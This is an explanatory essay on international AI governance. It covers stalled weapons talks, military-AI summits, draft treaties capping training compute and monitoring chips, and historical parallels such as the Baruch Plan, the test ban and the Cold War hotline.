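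States can escape the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference, and the General Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines also negotiated outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage states outside it from using them, but it would do little to stop two great powers' automated systems from reacting to each other. Consensus has occasionally produced binding rules, as in 1995, when the convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely.

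Non-binding statements have not been much easier to agree on. At the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final text but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles, and the United States and China both declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The declaration imposed no legal duties, so the burden of compliance can hardly explain the refusals. The two powers may prefer to deal with each other directly.

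### Treaties to limit advanced AI

None of these talks would limit how capable a model may become. Several groups outside government have drafted treaties that would.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is among the strictest proposals. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if it arrives soon, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and monitor those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

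The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster below the chip limit could not easily produce a banned model. But if algorithms improved threefold every year, a capability that needs 10^24 operations today would need a tenth as many in about two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, although research is much harder to check than large chip clusters.

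This draft sets a ban, but others set a trigger for oversight instead. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a threshold above which developers would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. States would give up less while models seem safe, but they would have to trust the institutes' judgement when they had the most to lose from a pause.

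The drafts also differ on how to deal with states that stay out. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international body certify countries instead of companies. Certified countries would not import products made with AI from uncertified countries or sell them the chips they need. As with the Montreal Protocol, joining would become more attractive as more countries joined. Trade penalties work well on a state that wants to sell software, but less well on one that expects superintelligence to make it dominant.

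Scher and colleagues would go further against such a state. Their coalition would withhold chips and impose sanctions, and as a last resort its members could sabotage or attack a dangerous project, even in a country that had never signed the treaty. Acting under treaty rules might be safer than the sabotage by single states that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, but the rules would not make an attack on a nuclear-armed state much safer.

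The most demanding idea is to let only one institution do the dangerous work. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes one secure international laboratory for advanced AI and a moratorium everywhere else. The laboratory would have no competitors, so its staff could take their time.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A state leading in AI would face the same dispute over whether to hand over its models before or after its rivals accept inspection. The institution would also hold great power, so states would have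 to settle who appoints its directors and what happens if one member seizes the laboratory.

### Starting with few states or many

A treaty between the United States and China alone would cover most of today's computing power for AI. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in their sample and China 15 per cent. Two governments can also negotiate in private, share secrets they would not tell a hundred others, and change the rules quickly when the technology changes.

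A small agreement leaves room for outsiders to catch up. Suppose the members freeze their computing power at 90 units, while outsiders start with 10 units and double them every year. The outsiders would match the members in a little over three years, and sooner if developers moved abroad to escape the rules. Small groups can also write rules that suit themselves. A country with no say in a treaty between the United States and China, for example, has less reason to inspect its own data centres to help enforce it.

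The ban on nuclear testing began as a small agreement and grew. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Moscow and agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than a hundred other states signed within months. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The ban was still useful, because fallout rose with the number of tests and the members had been doing most of the testing. It would have been much less useful if a single test by a non-member could have caused a global catastrophe.

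Whether an AI agreement should begin with a few states or many depends on the hazard. A hotline or a rule against automated retaliation needs only a few parties, because the danger is mainly between them. A limit on capability could start with the two leaders, but it would need wide membership before others caught up. Requiring every state to join at the outset would give the most reluctant one a veto, as the weapons talks do.

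### Whether rivals use talks to slow each other

Sceptics suspect that a rival will talk about safety to gain time and keep working while American developers pause. Some people in China suspect that American warnings about AI are meant to keep China behind. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. According to VOA, he thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

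The nuclear testing moratorium that began in late 1958 gives the sceptics some support. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban, but on 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with dozens of explosions, which it must have been preparing during the talks. The American government had reserved the right to resume testing, but it was less ready to do so.

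Narrow agreements have nevertheless survived deep hostility. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were only going to investigate. In 1972 the two navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and their officers kept meeting to review incidents even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

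Neither agreement made one side weaker than the other, so neither side had much to gain by cheating. For the same reason, the sceptics' argument is strong against a pause that nobody can check but weaker against an incident hotline, which slows no one's research. Bessent told CNBC that requiring human involvement in major military operations had nothing to do with competition, but that is less certain, because a slower decision can lose a battle and each side would want to know that the other was keeping the rule. McGuire himself thought dialogue could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence, though he expected little else from it.
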